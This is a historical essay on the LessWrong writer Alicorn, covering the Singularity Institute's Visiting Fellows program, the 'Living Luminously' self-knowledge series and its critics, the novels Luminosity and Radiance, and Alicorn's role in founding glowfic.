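# Alicorn and the Early Rationalist Community's Concern with AI Risk

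## How early LessWrong led readers to AI-risk work, and where Alicorn stood

Alicorn is the pen name of an early contributor to LessWrong, a group blog and forum on human rationality. Alicorn wrote "Living Luminously", a 2010 series of essays on self-knowledge, for the site. Alicorn also writes fiction, including *Luminosity*, a 2010 fan novel that reworks *Twilight*. Goodreads lists a dozen works by Alicorn.

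The essays and the novel belong to the history of AI risk (the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) because of where they appeared and who read them, though neither is about AI. LessWrong's founder worked for a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk, and in 2009 and 2010 it was looking for volunteers among the blog's readers.

### LessWrong, the Sequences and the Singularity Institute

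The nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, is the older of the two. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding to July 2000, and it later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, at first thought the job was to build a general AI in one concerted effort. He later decided that the hard part was making the AI "Friendly", so that its goals stay compatible with human survival and welfare, and he could not find enough qualified people who understood that problem and took it seriously.

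According to LessWrong's own history page, Yudkowsky grew frustrated in the early 2000s with people on a mailing list who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then did the research himself but made less progress than he wanted. So he decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research required until there was a culture that could keep supplying researchers while he returned to the technical work.

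Yudkowsky taught through blog posts. From November 2006 he wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson on a blog called Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 his posts there became the first content on LessWrong, which let other people post from 5 March. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, he arranged this material into "sequences", sets of posts on one theme to be read in order. Readers call the whole collection, which covers reasoning, ethics and AI, the Sequences. Members voted each other's posts and comments up or down, and everyone could see each member's total, known as karma. The site was small by internet standards, with a little over 15,000 pageviews a day at its peak.

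Late in 2011, Luke Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* why the institute thought a blog about cognitive bias was a good place to look for AI researchers. In most sciences, he argued, a bad theory eventually fails a test, but nobody can set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines far outstrip human intelligence) as an experiment. People therefore have to reason their way to the right answer beforehand, on a subject that stirs up strong feelings and conflicts with common assumptions. Someone who reasons badly may not see that there is a problem. If that is correct, practice in reasoning is preparation for AI-risk work, and people who practice it for fun are worth recruiting.

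Even when defending his own organisation's spending, Muehlhauser claimed only that a subset of the LessWrong community contributed to work on AI. A commenter on the site told the institute, more harshly, that several years of blogging had not produced one full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, replied that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing real commitment, some by starting doctorates in AI, but that the institute had not had much of a core team for them to join. The site seems to have been better at getting people interested than the institute was at employing them, which would explain why some of the readers who took up the cause gave money or did odd jobs but never did any research.

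### From reader to Visiting Fellow

Readers went from reading the essays to commenting on them, then to attending a local meetup, staying in the institute's shared house, and finally taking a job or donating regularly. Many must have stopped partway, but no published figures show how many or at what stage.

The stay in the house was part of the institute's Visiting Fellows program, which began in June 2009 and followed a summer internship in 2008. That summer, 15 LessWrong members gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area. In December, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) opened the program to applicants all year round (SIAI being the institute's initials). Salamon, who worked there, offered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. She wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired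 to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. She also listed many optional assets, including great mathematical skill, a legal background and an interest in other people. Fellows might work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), draft academic papers on AI risk, publicise a forecasting website, tidy the LessWrong wiki or write good LessWrong posts.

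Much of the call was addressed to capable people who, Salamon wrote, had held back because they doubted that they were good enough. She asked them to "Let us be the one to say 'no'." Several commenters said they had been scared off by an older institute document about the programmers it hoped to find, which had suggested that even the best on the planet might fall short. Yudkowsky replied that the document concerned only the team that would one day write the AI, and that Salamon could work with a far wider range of people than he could. At an early count, 19 people had emailed her.

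One young reader replied that, after many essays and videos, it was only now sinking in that people at the institute treated existential risk as "a Real Problem" and were working on it. Salamon advised the reader to practise weighing evidence, learn programming or mathematics, get better with people, and learn to finish things. She also asked this reader, and anyone else who was serious, to write to her privately, because in her experience people chose better when they talked the choice over with someone.

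Another commenter asked why the institute was recruiting amateurs when Google, Intel and IBM employed professionals. Yudkowsky argued in that discussion that people trying to build general AI were not working on making it Friendly, so expertise in building it did not guarantee interest in making it Friendly. This was a reason to look outside the industry, but nobody in the exchange tried to show that a blog's readers were the best alternative.

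By May 2010, when *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) was posted, stays ran from a week to three months, and applicants emailed a CV and a few sentences. The post made a grander pitch than before, arguing that averting human extinction was the most important task in the world, that so few people were working on it that one more might change the outcome, and that the institute had gaps a newcomer could fill. Readers commented "email sent", and others voted these comments up. One commenter justified the votes by citing an essay of Yudkowsky's, which observes that online groups tend to be loud in disagreement and silent in agreement. Voicing agreement, a habit the Sequences recommended, was helping the institute recruit in a small way. A sceptic asked how the institute could be confident of influencing the far future for the better, read its introductory material, and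 remained unconvinced that Friendly AI was a high priority.

Several people described what they did after getting involved. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday at the house in 2009, returned that autumn, and looked for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly to have money to donate and partly to stay close to the projects. Muehlhauser had assumed he was not special enough even for an unpaid fellowship until a volunteer persuaded him over Skype to apply. Within nine months of that first contact, he was running the institute. In December 2010, a former fellow posted the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* on LessWrong, asking for donations so that the institute could write more papers. These accounts all come from people who enjoyed themselves and stayed in touch, since readers of the Sequences who drifted away wrote no testimonials.

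In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed institute staff, who told him that the program cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. A full year at that rate would cost $180,000, more than a third of the roughly $500,000 that the institute was spending annually. His notes are inconsistent about whether every fellow or only three people received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. Staff described the program as mostly a way to have interesting people around for a few months. Karnofsky accepted much of the argument for AI risk but doubted that the institute had the right team or approach.

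By then the program was nearly over. The institute had planned to leave the Santa Clara house for a larger space in Berkeley at the end of November 2010, and the fellowships in their existing form were due to end in late March 2011. A ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp" replaced them that summer.

### Mike Blume's account

The fullest account of how one person followed this route comes from an interview in the spring of 2010. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, Kaj Sotala, then a Visiting Fellow blogging about the stay as xuenay, interviewed a housemate, Mike Blume, a former doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California at Santa Barbara.

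Blume found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit, while Yudkowsky was still writing for Overcoming Bias. He recommended the good ones to friends and was "vaguely aware on the side" that their author did AI research for something called the Singularity Institute. When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly questions, and became one of its more highly ranked authors. Then Salamon and her colleague Steve Rayhawk passed through Santa Barbara, and she proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk. He asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara to help with the 2009 summer program, and stayed on.

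Blume recalled being moved by an expected-value argument. With billions of lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome is worth as much, on average, as saving millions of people for certain. The result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and he did not say where it came from. Arguments like this have a known weakness, which LessWrong writers call Pascal's Mugging: if the stakes are large enough, even an absurdly small probability seems to oblige a person to act. Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he rejected any case for funding them that rested on an infinitesimal chance of success, and they said they rejected it too. One in a thousand is not infinitesimal, but it was a bold estimate for one physics student and one small nonprofit.

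At the house, Blume helped with a paper and concluded that other fellows were much more productive at writing them. He liked computers, so he took on technical support, set up a private copy of LessWrong where the group could discuss projects, and built a network connection for people working elsewhere. By the time of the interview he was interning at a fellow volunteer's startup and looking for a steady programming job, which he thought would let him pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns. This plan fitted his idea of what the program was for. He told Sotala that one strategy against existential risk was to hand the problem to a large, connected group of capable people, and that the program existed partly "to seed that community".

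Blume became a committed member of LessWrong through years of essays and months of posting, but he stayed in physics until he had a conversation with someone from the institute, whose job included such conversations. This is one man's recollection, given to a friend in the same house, and others may have needed less persuading in person. Still, it agrees with what the young reader wrote under Salamon's call, and it means a popular writer on the site could help keep people like Blume around without being the reason any of them changed careers.

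### Alicorn at the Santa Clara house

Alicorn was at the Santa Clara house in the spring of 2010, at the same time as Sotala and Blume. A LessWrong member who visited for two weeks around then named all three, along with Salamon and Nick Tarleton, among the site's "important people" it had been nice to meet. The visitor left feeling "in the network" and better placed to contribute to work on existential risk. Meeting the blog's known writers was evidently part of the appeal of a stay for its readers.

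In a May 2010 comment thread in which Alicorn took part, residents of the house casually encouraged readers to apply. They said stays could last three months, or longer if things went well, and that people also visited for a day or two to look around. They told anyone with any interest to email Salamon and not be shy. One resident offered the house cooking as a reason to apply. None of these invitations included an argument about AI. The thread shows Alicorn as part of the household extending this friendly welcome, but it does not record anyone applying as a result.

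Alicorn's stay ended some time in 2010. The two-week visitor, writing after the visit, understood that Alicorn had left, but no exact departure date is on record. There is also no record of Alicorn holding a job at the institute. Alicorn is not among the staff the institute described to GiveWell in February 2011, but that list dates from after the departure and would not mention a former guest or volunteer. Salamon's 2009 call had listed writing good LessWrong posts among the program's projects, so Alicorn was doing work the institute valued by writing essays there. It is unknown whether the institute ever asked Alicorn for the luminosity essays.

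Alicorn had a formal role on LessWrong itself. In the May 2011 thread *who are the lw editors*, one of the site's editors named Alicorn as one of three people then doing the job. Editors repaired formatting and tags, and the one who replied assumed that Yudkowsky alone chose which articles to promote to the front page. By September 2012 Alicorn was also moderating. During a quarrel that month over how to deal with trolls, Yudkowsky told readers that he had given Alicorn a free hand. This gave Alicorn real authority over the forum's tone, but not over what its members believed about AI.

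The public record from these years contains almost nothing about Alicorn's own beliefs on that subject. No essay or statement has come to light in which Alicorn argues that AI threatens humanity, or endorses or disputes the Singularity Institute's mission, though there may well be a passing remark in an old comment thread. Alicorn's living in the house does not settle the question either, because the Swedish developer, who had stayed there twice, told prospective applicants that they had to share the institute's interest in the issues but not its beliefs.

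## The essays on self-knowledge and community norms

Between 17 March and 6 April 2010, around the time of the stay at the Singularity Institute's house, Alicorn published a course in self-knowledge on LessWrong, made up of an introduction and eight short posts. Alicorn had written them all beforehand and released them at a pace that depended on readers' reactions. The posts teach people to notice what is happening in their own heads, to predict from it what they will do, and to change what they dislike.

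The posts fit Muehlhauser's later argument that practice in reasoning prepares people for AI-risk work, since someone who can tell that a belief comes from fear or vanity has a better chance of correcting it.

### What luminosity means

The introduction, *Living Luminously* (2010), defines luminosity as self-awareness. A mental state, such as an emotion, a memory, a belief or an "alief" (a gut reaction that persists despite a contrary belief, like fear of a monster in a film), is luminous when a person has it and knows it. Accuracy is part of the definition, so a confident but mistaken account of one's own motives does not count. Alicorn was also interested in patterns over time. People can know that they are angry now without knowing what usually makes them angry.

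Alicorn took the word from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* and changed its meaning. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are, even if they don't actually know it. He also does not quite restrict the term to mental states.

Williamson argues that almost nothing is luminous in his sense. His example is someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually, feels hot by noon, and pays attention all morning to whether they feel cold. The feeling changes too little from one millisecond to the next for them to notice. Knowledge cannot be a lucky guess, so if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a millisecond later, when everything seems the same and they are almost as confident. If feeling cold were luminous, they could know at dawn that they feel cold, so they would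 still feel cold a millisecond later and could know that too, and so on until noon, when they actually feel hot. So at some point in the morning they must feel cold and be unable to know it. The same reasoning applies to any state that fades gradually, including most moods. The most disputable step is the one from knowing now to feeling cold a millisecond later. If feeling cold consists partly in judging that one does, the feeling and the judgement might stop together.

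Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to undermine Alicorn's project. It shows that people will miss some states near the borderline, while the posts deal with much larger failures, such as having no idea why one is irritable every Thursday. Alicorn wrote of being "not (yet) perfectly luminous", which suggests that perfect luminosity is attainable. If Williamson is right, it is not, but people can still become more luminous.

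### The method, with one example

The opening post gives three reasons to seek self-knowledge. The first is that people are fascinating, including oneself. The second is that people who can explain their quirks make life easier for their friends. Alicorn, for example, hates surprises and can explain exactly why nobody should hand over a wrapped present without saying what it is. The third reason, which matters most for the rest of the series, is that self-knowledge can make bad outcomes easier to avoid. Someone who always ends up at a bad point Z without knowing the route from A can only try to brake just before Z, but seeing the whole route may reveal an easy turning at G.

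Suppose an office worker keeps putting off phone calls. Resolving every morning to make them is an attempt to stop the procrastination at Z, the last step in the chain that leads to it, while the method is to look for an earlier step.

The method starts with guesses from outside, because people make many flattering errors when they introspect without training. Alicorn recommended findings from psychology, personality tests and honest friends, who find it easier to answer questions about a particular occasion than about one's character. The reader then asks what each guess predicts and when it last failed. If the office worker tests as an introvert, that might explain the calls, but the same person happily rings friends in the evening, so the guess needs narrowing.

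Several readers disliked this step. The tests Alicorn named included Myers-Briggs, which sorts people into sixteen personality types, and commenters pointed out that the evidence for it is weak and that vague descriptions seem to fit almost anyone. Alicorn had already called the tests unreliable and suitable only for a rough start. It is harder to defend telling readers to keep what sounds right and drop the rest, because judging what sounds right takes the same introspection that the step was meant to get around. Alicorn saw part of this problem and asked readers to check whether a description was wrong or merely unwelcome.

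The next exercise, which Alicorn considered the most effective, is to correlate affect, behaviour and circumstance. Affect means feelings and passing thoughts. Behaviour means what a person did; intentions count for very little, since people remember their good intentions selectively. Circumstance includes company, noise, time of day, hunger and tiredness. Each can influence the others, so it helps to note which came first. Surprising absences, such as feeling no sadness after a sad event, are also data. After two weeks of notes, the office worker finds that the calls get made early in the morning and late in the afternoon, when hardly anyone else is in.

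*Lights, Camera, Action!* (2010) recommends introspecting regularly and over a long period, because important thoughts can be brief and some moods vary with the seasons. Observing a thought changes it, so Alicorn suggests reviewing the last few minutes from memory, prompted by a half-hourly timer or an ordinary question like "What's up?". For example, an office worker who has just put the phone down without making a call might remember, when the timer goes off, thinking that people at the next desks would hear any mistake.

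People forget thoughts like that or tidy them up in retrospect. In *The Spotlight* (2010), Alicorn therefore told readers to express them by writing, drawing or even singing, and then to analyse the result as if someone else had produced it. Readers also label recurring feelings, and can invent words for them. The office worker writes "overheard" next to the thought about the desks, and a few days later writes it again next to a question left unasked in a meeting, so the trouble was being overheard rather than using telephones. One reader tried the exercise in the comments, was startled by how much the writer of the notes seemed to care about other people's opinions, and decided to find a way to confirm it.

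The reader then endorses some of the traits they have found and repudiates others. The office worker wants to keep caring about accuracy and to lose the fear of being overheard. Sometimes people decide to keep a supposed vice. In *Seven Shiny Stories* (2010), a set of fictional examples that Alicorn added in June, a character trying to eat better decides that life without pizza would be bleak, so she makes pizza a permanent exception and works harder on everything else.

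For conflicts too tangled to settle this way, Alicorn suggested pretending to be several agents, naming them and letting them argue. Plato and Freud had both divided the mind into parts, but Alicorn let readers choose their own. In one of the stories, a student who cannot decide whether to spend a year in Australia has Adventurer argue with Clingyness, and realises that his professor wants him to stay because he is her research assistant. The office worker might let the part that wants accuracy bargain with the part that wants the call over, and agree on two minutes of notes beforehand. Alicorn warned against steering these conversations, since a person who does so is only writing fiction about themselves. Alicorn also warned against letting the respectable parts shout down the rest, because a thwarted desire, such as one for cake, finds sneakier ways to influence behaviour.

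The last step is to test the model, and Alicorn's advice was to rig the experiment so that the new behaviour is likely to succeed. The office worker makes the next call from an empty meeting room, with notes, and it goes well. This is a sensible way to change a habit but a poor test of what caused it, because the room and the notes changed together. Making some calls with notes at the desk, and others without notes in the empty room, would separate their effects.

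### Relabelling a mood

Morendil, a regular commenter, complained under *The Spotlight* that a series on self-knowledge paradoxically revealed very little about its author. Alicorn replied that listing successes felt like bragging and that unsolved faults would make poor advertising, but then named three results: a higher usual level of happiness and the ability to get rid of many useless moods and to like people on purpose. Supplementary posts explained how to achieve the first and third.

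*Ureshiku Naritai* (2010), Japanese for "I want to become happy", describes a technique that begins with relabelling moods. If someone's mood is usually 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and they consider that normal, being at 2 gives them no reason to act. Alicorn relabelled 2 as a problem that needed immediate action and 5 as normal, even answering "fine" rather than "great" at 5.

What to do next depends on the number. At 2, a person needs remedies that are easy and always available, such as a favourite pair of socks, a folder of animal pictures or an early night, and if one fails, they try another. Starting a painting or exploring somewhere new takes too much effort to help at 2, but it can lift someone from 5 to 6 or 7. The person leaves unpleasant jobs until they are above 5. Alicorn compared this approach to sleep, which seems unproductive on any given evening but is worth the time over months.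 The approach could backfire on someone whose mood does not respond, since they would constantly remind themselves that something was wrong. Alicorn advised treating a failure as a sign that the person had not yet found the right remedy, and continuing to experiment.

### Objections

One commenter on the introduction warned that the series would look like a "WEIRD SELF-HELP CULT" to a newcomer. Someone replied that nearly all advice on changing one's own mind does sound weird, blamed the bad reputation of self-help on the people who buy it, and added that the site had cultier things on it, such as its opposition to death. That reply was unlikely to reassure a newcomer. Alicorn's introduction answers the concern better, because it offers techniques that had worked for one person, which anyone can try with a timer and a notebook without joining a group, and warns that this person might be a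 case of "results not typical".

Another commenter identified the method as cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to record and question their thoughts. The close resemblance weakens any claim to originality, though it might also be encouraging, since the therapy has a clinical track record. But much of that record comes from patients working with a therapist, who can notice when an account is self-serving, while a reader of blog posts has to notice this alone.

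A commenter on the opening post argued that psychological evidence counts against introspection as a route to self-knowledge, and that people form more accurate models of themselves by watching their own behaviour as they would a stranger's. Readers of *Lights, Camera, Action!* discussed the history of introspection in psychology. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychology laboratory in Leipzig in the nineteenth century, used observers trained to report their inner experience. One commenter recalled that introspective results had come to depend on which theory dominated the laboratory where the observers studied, and that behaviourism was partly a reaction to this failure. The same commenter thought that introspection makes people think their reasoning has improved when it hasn't. If that is right, readers who have just learned to look for several agents in their heads will probably find some,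 whether or not the description is accurate.

A reply to a similar doubt under the introduction conceded that nobody else can see what a person observes inwardly. But the person can turn those observations into an explicit model, tell other people about it, and check its predictions against later behaviour. Much of the method relies on outward evidence, including friends' opinions and the rule that deeds outweigh intentions. But it has no independent judge, and people can easily make their own predictions come true, for example by predicting that they will skip the gym and then skipping it.

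Alicorn reported that settled models of this kind were correct most of the time and typically matched other people's conclusions. Their accuracy is hard to assess without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since easy ones such as "I will drink coffee tomorrow" are usually correct too. Later, Alicorn considered reading widely on introspection, perhaps for a second edition. When a commenter predicted that this would be an exercise in confirmation bias, Alicorn answered that there was little theory to confirm, because the series was mostly about what had worked for Alicorn personally.

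### What readers took up

Readers gave the concrete posts higher scores. The scores listed under the introduction fall from 78 for the opening post to 24 for the last, though the one on multiple agents has 55. *Ureshiku Naritai* has 247 and *Seven Shiny Stories* 146. For comparison, an essay that Yudkowsky posted three days before the series began has 137. One reader called the stories the first luminosity post that had made sense, and said the earlier ones now made sense too. Another, who had followed Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong since about 2007, had got only disconnected pieces from the series until the stories showed how to act on them. A third arranged to receive emails at random intervals, copying a character who uses text messages to catch herself thinking. These readers commented too early to know whether a habit would last. One later commenter had thought little of the posts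 at first, but on rereading them reported having absorbed them and fixed some problems as a result.

The series also led readers to introspect in public. Alicorn invited them to post samples of their thoughts, and later to list their inner agents and write dialogues between them, and many did. In the discussion under *Lights, Camera, Action!*, more than a dozen people described what thinking feels like to them, from inner conversations to jamming concepts together like Lego. A forum devoted to correct reasoning made room for this kind of talk, though the threads don't show whether the habit spread beyond them.

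Some readers found the series while joining the community. One had found rationalist fiction interesting but not especially relevant, then skimmed the Sequences and saw that luminosity closely matched an idea they had been developing as "radical self-knowledge". This convinced them that at least some people in the subculture "probably knew what they are talking about". Between 2010 and 2014, eight comments in threads where new members introduced themselves linked to *Living Luminously*. Regulars may have posted some of these links as recommendations, and newcomers who had already read the series may have posted others.

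Local groups used the essays for years. Announcements for meetups in Durham in April 2013 and Atlanta in September 2014 link to the series, and a Chicago reading group scheduled three sessions on it in February and March 2017. There is no record of how many people came. Later posts also linked to the essays. Alicorn's own *Polyhacking* (2011) links to both the series and *Ureshiku Naritai*, though this is little evidence of anyone else's interest. A popular 2020 post on effort and pain and two posts from November 2025 also link to *Ureshiku Naritai*.

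The wiki entry *Luminosity*, written by Vladimir_Nesov and Raemon and last updated in 2022, describes "luminosity" in the past tense as Alicorn's term and says that more recent posts tend to use "introspection". The entry appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, but the only works it refers to are the essays and the novel, whose heroine practises the skill.

A later LessWrong writer described the idea of multiple inner agents as popular among rationalists and thought that Alicorn had probably been the first in the community to suggest it explicitly. The writer also noted that the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, taught a version of it. That version, however, came from internal family systems, an existing school of therapy. Similarly, a LessWrong post of August 2010 links to Alicorn's series but drew on a different member's model of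 the divided mind.

One reader's use of the technique did involve AI risk. This person, who had supplied some of the evidence for Alicorn's post on multiple agents, listed more than a dozen inner voices. One was a "Utilitarian Module" that cared most about making sure the arrival of superhuman AI went well and resisted anything that might distract from that goal. The reader considered this module dangerous and was trying to persuade it to cooperate with the others. Another voice, a sense of urgency added later, had gone into a permanent panic over existential risk. This was not a typical use of the technique, since Alicorn's post had cautioned against keeping so many agents. The reader had evidently taken up the cause already and was using the method to cope with it.

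## The novel Luminosity, its sequel and glowfic

The short stories that Alicorn added to the essays made the method clearer to several readers. The novel *Luminosity*, also from 2010, runs to about 214,000 words. Its description on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own names as its sources the essays and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan novel he began publishing that year.

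### How the stories were meant to teach

HPMOR became the model for rationalist fiction, in which characters solve problems by explicit reasoning that the reader can follow and copy. In Yudkowsky's version, a professor has raised Harry to think like a scientist, and Harry takes that training to a school of magic.

Because the setting is borrowed, readers already know it and what the original character did there, so they can see what changes when the character thinks harder. The story shows the character's reasoning, and the author hopes readers will pick up the habit. Fiction can also reach people who would never finish a course of essays. Years later, one LessWrong commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had noticed that people spent many hours a week on novels and none on becoming more rational, and that the Sequences felt like work to them.

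### Bella and her notebooks

In Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*, the teenager Bella Swan moves to the small town of Forks and falls in love with Edward Cullen, one of a family of vampires who live on animal blood. Alicorn kept that world and its history but changed Bella. Alicorn told LessWrong readers that Meyer's Bella could have become this one by making a few different choices at nine, ten or eleven, whereas the original Harry Potter could never have become Yudkowsky's. The other characters are meant to be the same people, reacting to a different Bella.

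The most visible result of those choices is that Bella keeps notebooks of whatever crosses her mind, as the essays had recommended, and regularly asks herself what she wants and how to get it.

Bella's habit of thinking things through in writing changes the plot early on. Edward's sister Alice can foresee the consequences of people's decisions, so she sometimes answers questions that Bella has decided to ask but hasn't yet asked. Bella notices, and according to a Goodreads reviewer, this discovery brings her into the Cullens' secret much sooner than in *Twilight*. She then works out what she wants. She loves Edward and also wants never to die, so she arranges to become a vampire. Because a vampire's body can no longer bear children, she first has some of her eggs removed so that a surrogate can carry a child for her later. This fits the essays' advice to look for an early point at which a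 bad outcome can still be avoided.

Not all of Bella's success comes from the method. One LessWrong reader, who wanted a rationalist heroine to win by reasoning, pointed out that she has inborn advantages: telepaths cannot read her mind, and Edward finds her scent unusually tempting. Most new vampires can hardly resist human blood, and another reader credited luminosity for Bella's self-control. Alicorn corrected this, saying that Meyer's Bella had nearly as much control and that the novel's explanation is simply that people cope better when they know what to expect. Still, Bella is easier to copy than Harry, who is a prodigy, and one reader thought this made the novel a better advertisement for Alicorn's ideas than HPMOR was for Yudkowsky's.

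### Bella's failure, and *Radiance*

Bella becomes a vampire less than halfway through the book. Her plans then grow to include stopping vampires from killing people and offering immortality to anyone who will take it. The Volturi, the ancient vampires who enforce their kind's laws from Italy, stand in the way. Bella awakens the power of a group of shape-shifting wolves who might become allies, but the Volturi find out, enslave the wolves and attack her family. At the end of the novel she believes that Edward is dead, and she takes their young daughter, Elspeth, into hiding.

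Readers disagreed about whether this was a lesson. In Alicorn's *Luminosity Twilight fanfic discussion thread 3*, one wrote that if Alicorn had meant to show someone trying to be rational and failing completely, the book was a success. This reader blamed most of Bella's troubles on her overestimating how luminous she was. A reviewer on Goodreads blamed her for working alone, with no outsider to check her plans. Both criticisms fit the main weakness of the essays' method, which has no independent judge, and on this reading there is more to learn from the disaster than from the successes. But another reader in the thread thought that Alicorn had just dropped the lessons towards the end. This is plausible, because Alicorn warned at the head of the thread that the story came first wherever it conflicted with the teaching.

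Elspeth, who is half vampire, narrates the sequel, *Radiance*. Chelsea, a member of the Volturi who can create and cut emotional ties, removes Elspeth's love for her mother. Vampires and wolves are also subject to magical bonds that permanently fix their devotion on one person. Goodreads reviewers highlighted the questions of whether love that comes from outside interference is worth having and whether people would still be themselves with different memories. After rebels overthrow the Volturi, Bella takes power and forbids the killing of humans. One reviewer found it absurd that nobody objected to a ruler with her record.

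*Radiance* has about 300 ratings on the site, and *Luminosity* has about 600. Alicorn ruled out a third novel and planned to write short stories in the same setting before returning to other projects.

### Immortality, power and AI

The two books are about ending death, who should have the power to do it, and whom to save when not everyone can be saved. Readers took up the last question when discussing Bella's decision, as ruler, to let a well-behaved vampire live on donated blood. One asked whether this might be worse than murder, since the amount of blood a vampire would drain from one victim could save several patients if left in the blood bank. On TV Tropes' *WMG / Luminosity*, a page of fan theories, readers argued over whether the planet could support billions of vampires.

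In readers' accounts, neither plot contains an artificial intelligence. The nearest thing is one fan's theory, on the same page, that becoming a vampire resembles uploading a mind to a computer, because a vampire keeps thinking even when its brain is in pieces.

The books share a transhumanist premise with many people who worried about AI risk. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and some sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A reader in a 2010 discussion thread wrote that Bella's awkwardness about persuading other vampires not to eat people was exactly how it felt to urge cryonics on acquaintances. Alicorn had not thought of that parallel and saw the quarrel over eating people as a plainer disagreement about ethics, but had knowingly included cryonics as a theme, and described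 turning into a vampire as "the cryonics insertion".

Someone who believes that death is a problem to solve has a reason to fear human extinction, but could equally well spend a career on ageing research, or want powerful AI as soon as possible in case it finds a cure. To worry about AI, a reader must also believe that machines will surpass people, that the machines' goals may be incompatible with human survival, and that people can do something about it in time. The Sequences argue for these claims, but readers' accounts of Alicorn's novels contain no arguments for them.

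A later LessWrong thread, *Need help with an MLP fanfiction with a transhumanist theme*, shows how a reader could get from Alicorn's fiction to AI risk. The writer was planning a *My Little Pony* story in which a newly immortal pony wants to make everyone else immortal too, and told Alicorn that the idea might never have come without *Luminosity* and *Radiance*. The writer wanted good arguments against the pony's plan but could not find any. A commenter replied that immortality in that world comes with enormous magical power, so a single badly chosen pony could destroy everybody. The commenter then asked how anyone would persuade a Friendly AI to raise up everyone who wanted it, instead of only those it judged safe. The writer conceded that the plan would be far too dangerous if every immortal were that powerful, and decided to make the magic weaker. The discussion reached existential risk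 and AI only because someone in it already had those subjects in mind.

Bella's ambition may be a closer link than her immortality. In its May 2010 call for fellows, the Singularity Institute told readers that one more person might change humanity's future, and Bella acts on much the same belief about herself. One LessWrong reader had enjoyed the notebooks and meant to recommend the novel to friends and relatives who liked *Twilight*, but lost the desire after about twenty chapters. The reader intensely disliked Bella's plan to take over the world and complained that she had undergone a "core personality overwrite" rather than learned to reason better. The reader saw *Twilight* as a story of love and family, and thought Alicorn had missed the chance to show how to be rational with the people one loves. Someone else replied that taking over the world would be among the most rational things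 to do for a person capable of it.

Alicorn agreed that Bella's personality had changed. She wrote that her Bella had the same basic resources as Meyer's heroine but had made different choices a few years earlier and become a different young woman. This answer fits the book's premise but weakens the book as a demonstration, because if the notebooks and the personality changed together, readers cannot tell which explains what Bella does.

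### Readers the novel brought in

The novel did lead some people to the essays. One reader had avoided them because they looked like New Age self-help, as a commenter on Alicorn's introduction had feared they would. The novel "finally persuaded" this reader to try them, and the reader found them sensible and down to earth. Another reader, who had found the essays hard to start, began the novel as an introduction to them and reported early on that Bella's habits seemed excellent.

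*Luminosity* also brought a few newcomers to LessWrong. One had moved over from a large fan fiction site, and another's first post was a question about the last line of *Radiance*. But more people probably came to the novel from rationalist writing than the reverse. A Goodreads reviewer expected it to attract more fans of Yudkowsky's *HPMOR* than of *Twilight*, and others on the site had come to it from *HPMOR* without having read *Twilight*, so they already knew something of its subject. None of these readers mentions becoming interested in AI risk because of the novel.

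### Glowfic

Alicorn next contributed to the community's fiction through glowfic, in which two or more authors tell a story by taking turns to post on a forum, each writing as their own characters. A small picture beside each post shows which character is acting, and authors change it to match the character's mood, sometimes posting a picture with no words. The same character may appear in several worlds, in versions that share a past up to some point and then diverge, much as Alicorn's Bella diverges from Meyer's.

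Alicorn started glowfic with another writer, Kappa, on the blogging site Dreamwidth, according to Glowfic Wiki's *Real quick glowfic 101*. The wiki's *Timeline of Notable Community History* dates the first thread to September 2012. In March 2014 Alicorn set up a board where the writers could talk. That July another member, Lambda, coined the word "glowfic", after the light-themed titles of existing stories such as *Effulgence* and *Incandescence*.

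Glowfic Wiki's *General information* traces glowfic's turn-by-turn writing to an older role-playing tradition on Dreamwidth, which also gave it a bar at the end of the universe where characters from different worlds can meet. The glossary shows that much of the custom comes from the two founders, Alicorn and Kappa. "Moiety" now means any one author's characters, but it first referred only to Alicorn's (green) and Kappa's (purple).

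### Project Lawful

Yudkowsky later used glowfic for a work openly concerned with AI. In *ProjectLawful.com: Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words* (2022), he announced *Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, which he was writing as Iarwain with an author known as lintamande. The story eventually reached about 1.8 million words.

Its hero, Keltham, comes from dath ilan, an alternative Earth where people are very good at reasoning and at acting together. He dies in a plane crash and wakes in Cheliax, a poor, medieval country whose rulers serve Hell. They hide this from him, get as much science from him as they can, and try to corrupt him before he finds out. He gives lectures on logic, probability and how to make consistent choices. Yudkowsky and lintamande write different characters, so when Keltham and his hosts try to outwit each other, a different author is reasoning for each side.

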